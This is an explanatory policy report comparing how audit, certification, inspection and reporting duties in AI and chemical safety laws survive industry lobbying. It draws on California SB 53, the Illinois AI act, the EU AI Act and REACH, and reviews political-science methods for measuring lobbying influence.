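# Which verification mechanisms survive industry lobbying when AI safety rules are drafted

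## Verification mechanisms and how safety laws are drafted

A verification mechanism is a legal duty or power that lets someone check whether a company meets its safety obligations. Laws on chemicals, medical devices, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) all contain several, such as outside audits, product certificates and deadlines for reporting accidents. These mechanisms often become weaker between the first draft and the final law. Companies and their trade associations lobby throughout the drafting, but so do campaign groups, and legislators also change their minds because of cost, timing or legal concerns. Comparing successive drafts of a law shows which mechanisms survived, but it is harder to establish why.

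California and Illinois recently made opposite decisions about requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2025 California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, a bill on these developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), listed that removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Ten months later the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The two laws share most of their definitions and apply to developers of the same size, so the difference must come from the legislatures or the timing.

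### Eight ways of checking a company

EU product law uses a procedure called conformity assessment to show that a product meets legal requirements. In a self-assessment, the maker carries out this procedure alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prescribes self-assessment for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a system on the market) checks and confirms that its own quality management system and technical documentation comply.

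The alternative is certification by a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to certify products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body studies a high-risk AI system's technical documentation, accesses the training and test data where necessary, and runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons, and returns for periodic audits. The provider chooses the notified body but must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another.

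In a third-party audit, as in the Illinois law, an outside body that the company does not control checks the company's compliance. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defined auditing more broadly, as a structured process that compares an entity's behaviour with principles, regulations or norms, so even a self-assessment counts. The narrower definition is useful because it separates checks by outsiders from checks by the company itself.

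In external evaluation, people outside the company test the AI model. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission may test a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and other firms can build into their products) or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission may also demand access to the source code.

Inspection is the most intrusive power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets officials of the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises certain AI systems, enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. The regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

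The other three mechanisms bring information to an authority, which then decides what to check. Registration requires a company to list itself or a product in an official database. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to file a yearly statement with their identity and contact details. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority about a serious failure within a set time. In Illinois the limit is 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in immediate danger. Whistleblower channels give employees a protected way to report problems the company hasn't disclosed, and Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous channel.

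The table takes one law as the example for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Who checks | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (AI Act) | The provider | The provider | The provider; authorities if they ask |
| Notified body (AI Act) | A certifier, usually of the provider's choice | The provider | The provider gets the full decision; the certificate is for others to rely on |
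| Third-party audit (Illinois) | An auditor whom the developer hires | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions |
| External evaluation (AI Act) | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | The Commission; the provider if a case follows |
| Inspection (AI Act) | The AI Office | The AI Office, which can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules | The AI Office; the public sees its final decisions |
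| Registration (Illinois) | A state agency | Large developers, through fees | The agency |
| Incident reporting (Illinois) | The agency and the attorney general | Large developers, through fees | Both offices; the public gets anonymised totals |
| Whistleblower channel (Illinois) | The company, or the attorney general | The company for its internal channel | Whoever receives the report |

Some of the gaps in the last column are due to secrecy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the first chamber passed, exempts incident reports and employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests.

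The company being audited or certified usually chooses and pays whoever does the checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat this as a threat to independence. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models or promote audits, so they have a stake in a larger market for audits. But that stake does not easily explain their concern about payment, since acting on it would make an auditor's business harder. Illinois took a middle course. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

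### How the EU makes a law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Officials in one of its departments write a draft, hold consultations, and meet companies and associations. Lobbyists have good access at this stage, and their influence leaves little trace because no public text exists yet. If officials remove a verification mechanism before publication, comparing drafts will not reveal the change unless someone leaks the earlier version. Consultation also prompts amendments to existing laws. The Commission traced its proposal to change the AI Act to talks with stakeholders throughout 2025.

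Once the Commission publishes its proposal, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out a position. In Parliament, a lead member called the rapporteur drafts a report and other members table amendments, sometimes using wording sent by an interest group. In the Council, national officials and ministers do the work, so a company can lobby in 27 capitals as well as in Brussels. Bodies such as the European Economic and Social Committee, which includes employers' groups and trade unions, also give opinions.

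Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then agree the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Lobbyists cannot attend, so they depend on contacts and leaked papers, which probably favours organisations with permanent staff in Brussels. Parliament and the Council vote after the trilogues. For the Digital Omnibus on AI, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

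Much of the detail in a safety law is settled after it passes. The legislators can empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which supplement a law or amend its less central parts. Under the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Commission could use a delegated act to move most high-risk uses from self-assessment to assessment by notified bodies, without a new law. Implementing acts settle procedure. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fixed how deep an external evaluation of a general-purpose model may go, up to the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission had first put a draft out for comment, as Digital Watch noted in *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure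 rules*, so companies could still argue about the depth of access two years after the AI Act had become law.

Technical standards give companies another late chance to influence the rules. European standards organisations write them in committees that include companies' engineers, and the law presumes that a product complies if it follows an official "harmonised" standard. For AI systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies, standards also affect who checks compliance. A provider that applies the harmonised standards in full may choose self-assessment. If no standard exists, and the Commission has not issued specifications in its place, the provider must go to a notified body. Codes of practice, which companies help write and can choose whether to sign, fill in the details of other duties.

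A law can also change before its duties begin. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start dates of the high-risk rules from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. In the preamble, the European Union's legislators blamed late standards and slow preparations in the member states. Neither is lobbying, but the same passage also mentions requests from stakeholders, and researchers can seldom use the record to separate lobbying cleanly from other causes.

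### How a US state makes a law

State bills follow a shorter path. A member introduces the bill, committees in each chamber hear witnesses and amend it, and both chambers must pass the same text before the governor signs or vetoes it. Lobbyists bargain with the bill's author and register their positions with the committees, whose published analyses often name the organisations that support or oppose the bill. This makes opposition easier to trace than in Brussels, where drafts rarely come with a similar list.

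A single amendment can replace a bill's entire text, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* did when it turned an existing bill into the AI safety act. Late amendments also leave little time to respond. California legislators removed the audit from SB 53 on 5 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the committee's approval on 11 September, the Assembly's vote on the 12th and the Senate's on the 13th. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

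Companies that lose in the legislature can ask the governor for a veto, and the threat of a veto may persuade a bill's author to cut parts of it beforehand. Legislators can still amend a signed law in the next session, before or after its duties start.

### A scale for what happened to a mechanism

Six outcomes are enough to describe every mechanism in the laws that follow, from the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006 to the American AI laws of 2026. An invented case shows how they differ. A government publishes a draft law on home battery packs. Each year a laboratory that the ministry appoints must test every maker's packs against the national fire standard, with free access to the factory. The laboratory publishes its full report, and a maker that refuses the test pays up to 4% of its turnover. By the time the law is final, one of these things has happened:

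- Dropped: the law contains no laboratory test.
- Made voluntary: makers may order a test, and those that pass may put a label on the box.
- Narrowed: only makers that sell more than 100,000 packs a year need the test.
- Delayed: the test is the same but starts four years later than in the draft.
- Kept: the wording may differ, but the test works as the draft intended.
- Strengthened: the laboratory may now also visit factories unannounced.

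The comparison starts from the first public text that contains the mechanism, so an audit that legislators add partway through drafting and later remove counts as dropped. A mechanism can receive two grades. Even a delay with no other change is suspect, because it gives opponents more time to seek an amendment before any company has to comply.

A mechanism is hard to grade when the law keeps its name but weakens its terms. Suppose the final battery law still requires "an annual independent laboratory test", but the maker now chooses the laboratory, sends it the packs to be tested and keeps the report private. A minister could truthfully announce that the test had survived, but it has lost most of its force and should be graded "narrowed". Brundage and colleagues warn of the same danger when they write that AI audits could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". Such losses can be found by checking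 six features of a mechanism, and a clear loss on any one of them is enough to grade it "narrowed".

The first question is who appoints the checker, which is separate from who pays. For the high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission now assigns any certification to a notified body, but the provider still pays.

The second feature is the standard the checker applies. Mökander and colleagues criticised the first draft of the AI Act for its vague concepts and asked legislators to turn them into verifiable criteria. An auditor who must decide whether a company's risk management is "appropriate" has few specific requirements to enforce, especially if the company wrote its own risk policy.

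Access varies widely even within one law. A notified body may examine a trained AI model only after exhausting all other reasonable means, but the Commission's evaluators can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the start.

Audit frequency matters more for software than for most products because developers keep changing the software. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. This is a serious objection to yearly audits with no extra review after a major change.

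A notified body sends its periodic audit report to the provider, while an Illinois developer must publish its auditor's report with redactions. What the public learns from that report depends largely on how much the developer may redact.

The last feature is the penalty. A company can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it resists an AI Office inspection. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation, including failure to commission any audit, at $1 million. The audit duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

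## How lobbying influence is measured

Political scientists distinguish lobbying success from lobbying influence. A group succeeds if it gets the outcome it wanted, but it has influence only if it helped to cause that outcome, which is much harder to prove. For example, if companies object to a clause and legislators delete it for an unrelated reason, the companies have succeeded without having influence.

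Researchers measure lobbying influence in four main ways. They compare what groups asked for with what the final law required, search amendments for wording from lobbyists' papers, use documents and interviews to reconstruct how a decision was made, or examine official data on lobbyists' spending and meetings.

### Comparing requests with the final law

The first method is called preference attainment. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, applied it to individual disputes within EU proposals. For each dispute they asked a Commission official to place every group's preferred outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. The official then placed the final law on the same scale, along with the "reversion point", which is the situation that would exist if no law passed. A group's score is

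score = |preferred outcome − reversion point| − |preferred outcome − final law|

A positive score means the law moved policy closer to what the group wanted. In a dispute over tyre noise, tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tighter limits, which was also the reversion point, so their position and the reversion point were both 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, and their position was 100. The EU settled on limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, which the official placed at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

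This method needs only each group's starting position and the final result, so it works even when all the lobbying was secret. Researchers can also apply it to hundreds of groups at once. But a group can score high by luck if a government or another lobby wanted the same thing. Groups may also ask for more than they expect to get, which distorts the starting positions.

Averages can also understate a group's influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a group that loses on 80% of issues but has considerable influence because it wins on the 20% it cares about most. A trade association that fails to stop a safety law but gets the yearly audit removed could be in this position.

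### What the large EU studies found

In *Die Macht der Informationen*, Klüver (2012) measured preference attainment by computer. The study covered 56 legislative proposals from 2000 to 2008 and 2,696 companies and associations that had answered the Commission's consultations on them. The program Wordfish placed each group's submission on a line according to how often it used particular words. It placed the Commission's preliminary draft, its official proposal and the final law on the same line, using summaries for the last two. Klüver counted a group as successful if the later text was closer to its position than the preliminary draft had been.

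In the average debate, 57% of groups succeeded between the preliminary draft and the official proposal. For the 42 proposals that became law by the end of 2010, an average of 54% succeeded between the preliminary draft and the final law. Companies' success did not differ significantly from that of other groups, including those campaigning for a cause. Groups were more likely to succeed when their whole side supplied more of the information, which Klüver measured by the length of the submissions. Each extra percentage point in a side's share of the information raised the odds of success by 2.2% at the proposal stage and 1.8% at the final stage. An earlier article on the same groups, *The contextual nature of lobbying* (2011), also found that the relative size of the two sides mattered and that the traits of individual groups had no systematic effect.

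Word counts are a rough guide to a group's position. Klüver checked them by asking groups to name their allies and opponents. Of the 347 groups that answered, the word-count program had placed about 80% on the expected side. That is accurate enough to divide groups into two broad camps, but less useful for a single clause, because a company can support a law's purpose and oppose only its audit requirement. Other researchers have questioned the technique as a whole, and Klüver (2015) replied that none of their objections rules it out.

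The sample may also miss groups that skip consultations and lobby by other routes, as Voltolini (2013) pointed out in *Book Review*, a review of Klüver's 2013 book on the same research. Klüver had to leave out REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, because more than 6,000 groups answered its consultation and analysing them would have taken more resources than all the other debates combined.

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall found, by contrast, that business groups did worse than citizen groups. Their data cover 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010, with 112 disputes and 1,043 recorded positions, 651 of them from business. Of the citizen groups, 65% gained from the final law and 12% lost, compared with 39% and 44% of business groups. The gap remained after they controlled for groups' technical knowledge, media attention and distance from the Commission's position.

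Their explanation is that most EU proposals regulate markets. The Commission wants to pass new laws, citizen groups and Parliament usually support it, and business defends the existing situation. This conflicts with the common view that industry usually wins in Brussels. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen conclude that business is no more influential than other interests.

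Business did better under some conditions, however. Its average score was 9.6 where groups disagreed little, compared with −8.7 where they disagreed strongly. It averaged 23.6 where Parliament had only a consultative role, and 7.7 on the 39 disputes with no citizen group involved. These conditions matter for verification mechanisms because rules about who appoints an auditor or what an accident report must contain probably attract fewer campaigners than the question of whether to regulate at all.

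The choice of starting point matters even more. Dür and colleagues measured gains from the reversion point, but a draft-to-final comparison starts from the first public text. Their median positions, on a scale from less to more regulation, show how much difference this makes:

| Position | Median |
|---|---|
| No new law | 0 |
| Business | 27 |
| Council | 38 |
| Final law | 50 |
| Commission | 70 |
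| Parliament | 90 |
| Citizen groups | 100 |

A citizen group at the median gains 50 points when success is measured from "no new law", and a business group gains 4. The business group gains 20 points when success is measured from the Commission's position, and the citizen group loses 20. These medians come from many disputes and do not describe any actual law, but they show how business can fail to stop a law and still get a weaker one than the Commission wanted. The Council's position also suggests that national governments could account for much of the weakening, with or without lobbying.

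Two features of the sample probably make business look weaker than it is. Dür and colleagues mostly chose proposals that at least two of five leading newspapers had mentioned, which leaves out many technical laws that got little press coverage. They also started with the Commission's published proposals, and business may already have succeeded before publication. *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, a later paper by Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, lists this as the first objection to its own finding.

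Digital policy may also differ from the average. *Lobbying success in EU digital policy* (Keane, 2020), a master's thesis, applied preference attainment to the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws and found that private interests dominated. It covered only eight groups for each law, so it is much weaker evidence than the larger studies, but its subject is closer to AI.

### Matching lobby papers to amendments

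Text reuse gives more direct evidence about a single clause. Researchers split lobby papers and amendments into short runs of words, and a program looks for identical or nearly identical runs. A common test of similarity counts how many characters must change to turn one passage into the other. Researchers then read the matches to remove standard legal phrases and quotations from the bill itself. Finally, they check whether the lobby paper came first and whether the amendment reached the final law.

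This method requires a computer program because there is so much material. Dür and colleagues note that members of the European Parliament received more than 3,000 proposed amendments to the data protection law. The LobbyPlag project applied the method to those amendments.

A long match between a lobbyist's text and a later amendment is strong evidence that the legislator used the lobbyist's wording. It doesn't prove that the lobbyist changed the legislator's mind, because a member who already opposed an audit may have wanted a ready-made text. Most amendments also fail or change during negotiations, so a copied amendment may have no effect on the law. Text matching misses requests that lobbyists make in conversation and officials put into their own words. It also works badly for deletions, because a request to "delete Article 12" leaves hardly any wording to match.

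### Reconstructing a decision

In process tracing, a researcher follows the steps between a lobby group's request and a decision. Dür lists what to look for: the group's preferences, its attempts at influence, its access to decision-makers, the decision-makers' response, how closely the outcome matches the group's preferences, and the group's reaction to it. The sources are letters, minutes, leaked drafts, press reports and interviews. Campaign groups used this approach to investigate the drafting of the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

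In a well-known 1995 study, Maria Green Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company leaders, helped bring about the treaty that prepared the EU's single market. Her evidence was that the group's members had access to leading politicians, its ideas appeared in the decisions, and its campaign coincided with the revival of European integration.

Process tracing is the best way to test rival explanations for a single decision, but it depends on records that may not exist. If a crucial conversation left no trace, a researcher may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Interviews only partly solve this. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid alarming opponents, while officials like to appear independent. On trade policy, campaigners and business lobbyists each complained about the other side's power.

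Researchers also disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that successfully opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The study's author judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objected that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. The objection is a good one for safety laws, where a technical question such as how often audits happen can determine whether a company faces any real check.

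Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Using both on the same decision is therefore safer than relying on either alone, although it takes more work and usually means studying fewer laws.

### Money, meetings and the Transparency Register

The fourth method uses the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbying organisations. The Commission and Parliament opened their joint register in 2011, and the Council joined under an agreement that took effect in 2021. Lobbyists must register for certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner, but they have no general legal duty to do so. Since late 2014, commissioners, their advisers and the heads of Commission departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

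Companies and trade associations declare their yearly lobbying costs within a range. They also list the people involved, the associations they belong to and the EU laws they are trying to influence. Consultancies name their clients and the income from each. Organisations that do not represent commercial interests instead declare their total budget and main sources of funding, so their figures are not directly comparable with companies' lobbying costs.

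The organisations supply these figures themselves. In 2015 the EU office of the campaign group Transparency International judged more than half of the register's entries inaccurate, incomplete or meaningless. In its 2024 audit of the register, the European Court of Auditors criticised gaps in the information about who funds non-governmental organisations and noted that the rules leave out unplanned meetings, phone calls and emails. The register also does not cover most lobbying of national ministries.

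Even so, the declarations are useful for judging the size of an industry's effort. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital sector's entries and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. The ten companies that spent the most accounted for about €49 million of this, and Meta alone declared €10 million.

Declared lobbying spending can rarely be linked to a single clause. A company declares one yearly figure for all its EU lobbying, from taxes to data protection. It lists the laws it worked on but not the amount it spent on each law, let alone each article. Trade associations pool money from many members, who may disagree about the clause. Published meeting records are more specific because they include a date and a subject, but a subject such as "AI Act" doesn't show what the participants discussed.

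High spending does not prove influence, since a company may spend most on the fights it is losing. Dür reports that an American project on 98 policy issues found financial resources to be a weak predictor of success, and that business did only slightly better than other groups.

Even these data are missing for older laws. Legislators adopted REACH in 2006, five years before the joint register opened. Nobody can look up what chemical companies spent on lobbying over REACH, and Dür noted in 2008 that EU lobbyists were still not required to register.

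### Studies of AI lobbying

Research on AI companies is newer and mostly describes how they try to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily.

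Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems and solutions policymakers consider. This happens largely before any draft exists. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as direct lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. These numbers measure how often experts raised each channel, not how much effect it has.

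*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed news articles published around major global AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, with similarities to the tactics of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage is a reasonable source for tactics that companies use in public, but a poor one for quiet requests to change an article of a draft law, because journalists seldom hear about them.

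In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies can capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that others cannot match. They counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through the information in public comments alone.

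They measured what officials received but not how far the comments changed policy. Companies can also present their evidence in private meetings. Tran and colleagues cite work on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies sometimes discuss a comment mainly to protect a rule from legal challenge, so even an official reply is weak evidence that the comment had an effect.

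### Separating lobbying from other causes

Suppose the final version of a law on home battery packs requires laboratory tests only from makers that sell more than 100,000 packs a year, the exact threshold the industry association requested. Lobbying may explain the threshold, but the tests may also have been too expensive for small firms, conflicted with an existing law, or faced opposition from several governments. Each explanation would leave different evidence.

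| Possible cause | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | A dated request for this change, contact with the person who drafted it, and similar wording afterwards | The change came before the request, or no group asked for it |
| Cost | Officials' own estimates, made before the change, show that small makers could not pay | Equally expensive duties survived where nobody lobbied against them |
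| Legal conflict | An earlier opinion from government lawyers identifies the problem | Drafters rejected a simple correction that would have kept the test |
| Government objections | Meeting records show which governments objected and when | Those governments changed position after industry approached them |

These causes often overlap. The association may have supplied the cost estimate or persuaded a minister to raise the objection, so a researcher has to find out where the figures and arguments came from. The researcher can also compare the clause with a similar one that cost as much but attracted no lobbying. If only the lobbied clause became weaker, cost alone is a less likely explanation.

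Legislators sometimes state their reasons for changing a bill. A California committee listed the removal of SB 53's audit requirement among changes made to meet opponents' concerns, which is unusually direct evidence that opposition mattered, though it doesn't identify which opponent was decisive. Official reasons also need checking against earlier documents, because a change is easier to defend in public as a matter of cost or legal clarity than as a concession to a company.

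A clause that survives unchanged is hard to interpret. Lobbyists may have failed to change it, they may have prevented a stricter version, or opposing campaigners may have cancelled out their efforts.

Changes made before publication are the hardest to trace. Leaked drafts, internal correspondence and early consultation papers may mention an option that the published proposal leaves out. But officials may avoid a strong mechanism because they expect industry to fight it. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction to any reform. In such cases, lobbyists don't need to ask for anything, so there may be no letter, meeting or deleted clause to find.

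## REACH: chemical safety data, 2001–2006

Early changes to the EU's chemicals regulation are better documented than those to most laws. The Commission put a full draft of REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) online in May 2003, five months before its formal proposal. With the proposal, it published a list of the main complaints about the draft and the changes it had made in response. REACH became law in December 2006.

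### How REACH works

Before REACH, a company that wanted to sell a new substance in the EU had to test it first, starting at a volume of 10 kg. Substances already on the market in September 1981 were exempt, and they made up more than 99% of the total volume. Authorities could demand tests on an older substance only after showing that it might pose a serious risk. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (EU Monitor, 2003), which accompanied the REACH proposal, explains that this was almost impossible without test results.

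In February 2001 the Commission published a White Paper, a policy plan that precedes a draft law. It proposed making companies responsible for supplying the safety evidence. Under the law that followed, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data, with more data required for larger volumes. From 10 tonnes a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report, which assesses the risks of the substance's uses and explains how to control them.

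The company assesses its own substance, with no notified body or outside auditor. When the agency receives a dossier, it runs a largely automated test of whether the dossier is complete. Unless the agency objects, the company can start production three weeks later. Registration is not an approval, and production could begin before any official has read the data. The agency examines the content of only some dossiers, in a procedure called a compliance check.

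Companies can also need authorisation for each use of the most hazardous substances, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. To get it, a company must prove either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk.

### The campaign, 2001–2003

The most detailed account of the lobbying is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bulldozing REACH* (2005). The campaign group took much of its material from a book published by Inger Schörling, a Green politician who had been Parliament's rapporteur on the White Paper. Both opposed the industry in this fight, so their account needs checking against other sources. The group tends to exaggerate, judging by one small check: it wrote that industry sent half of the responses to the 2003 consultation, while the Commission counted 42%.

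According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Chemical Industry Council (CEFIC) at first presented itself as a partner and offered voluntary programmes. This changed in June 2002, when Eggert Voscherau, vice-chairman of the German company BASF, became CEFIC's president. A year later Voscherau said the plans would "de-industrialise Europe". By then Jürgen Strube, also of BASF, was president of UNICE, the European employers' confederation, so people from one company led two of the main organisations opposing the law.

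Industry groups also paid for forecasts of job losses. In December 2002, a study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for the German industry federation BDI predicted that REACH would, in the worst case, destroy 2.35 million jobs in Germany and cut production by more than 20%. The consultancy's follow-up study in August 2003 lowered the jobs figure to 1.7 million. A group of German research institutes objected that the consultancy had used a static model, which ignored the economy's ability to innovate.

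The main disagreement was about indirect costs, which arise when a supplier stops making a chemical because registration is too expensive and its customers have to find a replacement. A review of 36 impact studies, which the Dutch government presented in October 2004, found broad agreement on the direct costs. But Corporate Europe Observatory reports that industry's studies put the indirect costs at up to 650 times the direct ones, while the Commission and the Nordic governments thought the two were similar. The job-loss figures were based on these indirect costs.

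CEFIC's own estimate also changed. It first expected testing alone to cost €8 billion over ten years. After an EU study in May 2002 put testing at €3.6 billion over 11 years, CEFIC argued that testing was only part of the burden and gave a total of €20–30 billion. The official estimate for the May 2003 draft was €12.6 billion, according to *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation* (Leblond, 2003), an article in the oil industry's trade press. CEFIC's total was about twice that, though it referred to an earlier version of the plan.

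The US government joined the lobbying against REACH. An April 2004 report by Congressman Henry Waxman revealed that the American Chemistry Council, the US industry's trade association, had in effect written the official US position. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, sent cables asking diplomats to focus on Europe's national governments, which would worry more about jobs than Commission officials would.

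The American Chemistry Council's president, Greg Lebedev, gave opposite accounts of how well the lobbying had worked. In 2003, while publicly demanding more changes, he called the consultation "a charade" that had produced only "a few perfunctory adjustments", according to *US chemical makers ask EU to revise new chemicals proposal*. In May 2004, he told industry members who had paid for the campaign that the lobbying had "paid off".

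On 20 September 2003 Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, the leaders of the UK, France and Germany, wrote to the Commission's president, Romano Prodi. They warned that REACH endangered the competitiveness of Europe's chemical industry. Heads of government rarely intervene before the Commission has published a proposal.

The timing makes the letter's effect hard to isolate. The consultation had closed on 10 July, and the Mail & Guardian's *EC ‘caved in to chemicals lobby’* (2003) reported that weakened drafts were already circulating by 3 October. Officials probably began most of the changes before the letter arrived. The governments had also been moving in this direction since at least March 2003, when the EU's leaders agreed that competitiveness must again be "placed centre stage".

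The size of the campaign is unknown because no lobbying register existed. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for its correspondence with the chemical industry, but the Commission refused. Two departments had estimated the correspondence at well over 1,000 documents. The group also asked 35 Brussels lobbying consultancies about their clients. Three replied, and none named a client.

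### What changed before the formal proposal

Trade journalists thought lobbying had weakened the plan before the first draft appeared. OGJ's *Industry wins concessions in proposed EU chemical regulations* (2003) described the May draft as a watered-down version of the White Paper. The draft was stricter in one respect, however, because it required chemical safety assessments from all manufacturers, importers and "downstream users" (companies that use chemicals in their own products or processes), and critics complained that this went further than the White Paper.

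The consultation on the draft lasted eight weeks. In the memorandum on EU Monitor, the Commission grouped the complaints by subject and set out its response to each:

- EU industry and foreign trade partners called the inclusion of polymers, the large molecules in plastics, excessive. The Commission exempted polymers from registration.
- Industry, some governments and trade partners objected to the cost of registering low volumes. The Commission reduced the tests for 1–10 tonnes and removed the safety report at that level.
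- Industry feared unlimited liability claims under a general "duty of care". The Commission replaced the duty with an explanation of the law's principles.
- Downstream users worried about business secrets. The Commission made some information, such as exact tonnage and customers' names, permanently confidential.

This is strong evidence that the complaints contributed to the changes, because the Commission itself made the connection. A speaker defending the proposal made it even more directly, saying in a speech reposted by SeedQuest that the Commission had cut the estimated cost by 80% "as a response to the Internet consultation". The speaker named the polymer exemption, the reduced data and the end of safety assessments below 10 tonnes as key changes.

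Other groups also got some of what they wanted. Environmental organisations, some governments and some companies wanted stronger rules on replacing dangerous chemicals, and the Commission added clearer references to replacement. Under public pressure, it also kept the number of animal tests down, although its scientific advisers had said that more were necessary. Public concern for animals therefore limited the safety data, as did industry's concern about cost.

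Some parts of the draft were also badly designed. One duty required suppliers to give customers a chemical safety report with their first delivery, years before much of the hazard data would exist. Environmental Expert's *REACH Heads Back to the Drawing Board* reported almost universal agreement that the duty was very onerous and of little value. Officials would have had reason to change it even without lobbying.

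In a memo of 16 October, the European Commission (2003) estimated direct costs to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years, more than €10 billion less than for the May draft. Including costs to downstream users, the total could reach €5.2 billion, according to the summary in Parliament's official file on the law, *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency* (European Parliament, 2003).

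Environmental groups called the result a shadow of the earlier plans. IEEP (2023), a policy institute, judged that the proposal kept the White Paper's approach and that the changes mainly aimed to reduce the burden. These judgements are compatible because the Commission kept the principle that companies must supply the data but asked for much less of it.

### The split vote of November 2005

In October 2005, Parliament's Environment Committee voted to accept lighter data requirements for substances in the 1–10 tonne band in return for more checking. The agency would have to check at least 10% of these registrations and could withdraw them if companies evaded the rules, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote. The committee also wanted safety reports from one tonne, as in the May 2003 draft.

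A compromise text from the UK Presidency (2005), which was chairing the national governments' negotiations in the Council, would require companies to supply full data on existing substances in the 1–10 tonne band only if the substances appeared to be high-risk. Basic physical and chemical data would be enough for the rest, but the high-risk substances would face three more tests than the Commission had proposed. For the 10–100 tonne band, the text removed one important test, saving industry about €80 million, and made it easier to skip others where people and the environment had no significant exposure.

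The full Parliament voted on 17 November. The socialist, centre-right and liberal groups had agreed on a compromise on registration, which passed by 438 votes to 144. It limited the data required for chemicals in the 1–10 tonne range and let companies justify skipping some tests for those in the 10–100 tonne range. According to the European Parliament's own summary, the provisions "were diluted" and the compromise "leant heavily towards industry".

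On authorisation, by contrast, Parliament voted for stricter rules, by 324 votes to 263. The socialists and liberals now voted broadly with the Greens and the left. Permissions would last five years at most, and companies would have to replace a dangerous substance as soon as a safer alternative became available.

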